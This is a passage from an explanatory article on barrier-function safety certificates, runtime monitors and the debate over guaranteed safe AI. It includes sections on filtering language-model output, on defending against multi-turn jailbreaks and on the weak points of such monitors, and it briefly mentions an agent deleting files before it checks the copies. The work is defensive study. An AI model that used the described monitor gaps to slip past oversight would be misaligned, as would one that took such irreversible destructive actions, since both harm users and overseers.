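Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier methods. Together these methods had verified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 results held under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had a condition that dReal found too close to call within its numerical tolerance, and four failed a stricter recheck. Some earlier work also leaves out a small area around the goal or replaces a function such as cosine with an approximation. A user who reads "verified" therefore needs to know which statement the verifier checked.

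### Checking the conditions during operation

When a full proof takes too much computation, an operator can check the conditions while the system runs. Dawson and colleagues describe a monitor that measures how fast h is changing and switches the system to a fail-safe mode if h rises too quickly. For a car, the switch may come too late because braking takes time.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, look ahead instead. At each observation, their monitor does the following:

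1. Calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time.
2. Verify the certificate's conditions throughout that region.
3. Raise a warning if the conditions fail anywhere in it.

The monitor has to check far enough ahead to cover its own delays and the fail-safe action. If it observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe takes T seconds, it must check 2ε + T seconds ahead and finish each check within ε seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop. With an observation every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to check 4.2 seconds ahead, during which the car could travel 84 m at constant speed. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor that meets these requirements warns before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid.

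Checking only the states that a system might soon reach can take far less work than checking all of them. The six-dimensional grid in the section on smoothness has 244 million points, but a straight path along one side of it has only 25. The monitor can't predict the exact path, so it has to check somewhere between 25 and 244 million points, depending on how well it can predict the next few seconds.

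A runtime monitor may interrupt the system at any time, whereas a proof before deployment can show that the system will never need to stop. Monitoring also requires a fail-safe action that is itself safe. Braking is usually safe for a car, but cutting the motors isn't safe for a drone in flight.

### What the proofs assume

A barrier proof applies to a real system only as far as its equations describe that system. The certificate for the car assumes braking of 5 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes provide only 2 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 m. At 45 m the certificate gives h = −5 and allows the state, although the car is already certain to crash.

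An engineer can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking that might occur. The certificate with a = 2 is valid on both roads, but it makes the car keep at least 100 m away at 20 m/s even when the road is dry. Dawson and colleagues describe similar methods for other disturbances with known limits. If the limits are unknown, engineers can estimate the error in the equations from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

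Sensor errors also increase the distance the car needs. If the measured distance may be 3 m too high and the measured speed 1 m/s too low, a car that appears to be travelling at 20 m/s needs a measured distance of 47.1 m instead of 40 m. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds about another 10 m. These corrections are straightforward when the largest possible error is known, but it usually isn't known for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images.

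The drone result from Shi and colleagues deals with part of this problem. Its eight-variable state includes four extra variables that describe errors in the estimated position and motion, so the proof covers how those errors develop. The proof still assumes that the sensor model is right.

The proof also assumes an unsafe set, which has the same limits as any other specification of harm. If the set includes only collisions with a wall, the proof doesn't rule out the car hitting a pedestrian.

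If the proof is correct, harm of the defined kind can happen only when an assumption fails:

P(harm) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

This is useful because assumptions about brakes and sensors are often easier to test than safety over a whole journey. But if the distance estimate is outside its stated limits on 1% of journeys, the bound on the probability of harm per journey can't be below 1%, however strong the proof is.

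### Barrier functions for language models

Text generation suits barrier functions well in one respect, because its dynamics are known exactly. The next state is the text so far plus one token. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) uses this to filter a language model's output. A text classifier serves as the barrier function, and the filter blocks tokens that would move the classifier's score too quickly towards the forbidden side.

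The weak point is the condition that h > 0 at every unsafe state. This requires the classifier to correctly classify every harmful text, which is the soundness that the certificate was supposed to establish. Checking every text is impossible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier could instead bound the classifier's score over boxes of activation vectors, but these boxes contain points that correspond to no text and may exclude the activations of some harmful texts.

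Looking ahead also matters less for a single answer than for a car. A chatbot can stop after any token, so an answer rarely becomes certain to cause harm before anything harmful appears in it. In a conversation, however, a user can lead a model to a harmful answer through a series of harmless-looking messages. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, represent a conversation as a changing state and train a barrier function to detect messages that lead towards harm. Here the dynamics are learned from example conversations, and real users may write messages unlike those in the examples.

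Stopping isn't always safe for software agents. An agent that has deleted the original files before checking the copies may already have caused a loss that no later refusal can prevent. But some rules for agents do have exact barrier functions. For a daily cap on payments, let h be the amount sent so far that day minus the cap. Then h starts at or below 0, is above 0 exactly when the agent has broken the rule, and doesn't change when the agent refuses a payment.

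Robots that plan with learned world models fall between these cases. Their latent safety filters apply similar conditions to compressed camera images, so the certificate does not cover any danger that the encoder discards. Dawson and colleagues add that when a generative model predicts future images, engineers also need to understand how its errors affect safety, which they considered an open problem in 2022.

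### The guaranteed safe AI debate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. In the car example, the model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule against hitting the wall, and the proof shows that h never becomes positive. For some systems, the proof would limit the probability of harm, as a supermartingale certificate does, instead of ruling harm out.

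The main objection is that no adequate model exists for the harms people worry about most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model and the data about the world's current state. For example, proving that a new sequence in a synthetic DNA order is harmless would require a model of what the molecule does in a human body and how any resulting disease spreads. Nobody has such a model, and a faster verifier wouldn't provide one.

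Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. How much detail it needs depends on the task and the specification. The car's certificate needs only a lower limit on braking, not a theory of rubber and asphalt. This reply answers the objection when engineers can find a cautious limit that still leaves room for useful actions. For synthetic DNA, the cautious choice might be to allow only sequences already known to be safe, which would rule out much of the research people want to do.

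Another possible reply is to use many models and require an action to be safe under every plausible one. The gate that Bengio and colleagues proposed, described in the section on calibration, works this way. It removes the need to pick the correct model in advance, but the guarantee still requires the correct model to be among the candidates.

Run-time monitoring is another partial solution. A monitor can detect when the world stops behaving as the model predicts and switch to a fail-safe action. This works only if the prediction error shows up before the harm does and a safe fallback exists, as when a car slows less than expected on a wet road but still has plenty of distance left.

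The objection is therefore strongest against a general-purpose AI that can affect people, organisms and institutions in ways that nobody has modelled, and much weaker against a drone in a known range of winds or an assistant with a spending limit. The results from Cao and colleagues suggest that AI will make certificates easier to find and check, so the model of the system may increasingly be what limits the guarantees. For example, someone still has to measure whether a car's brakes deliver 5 m/s².
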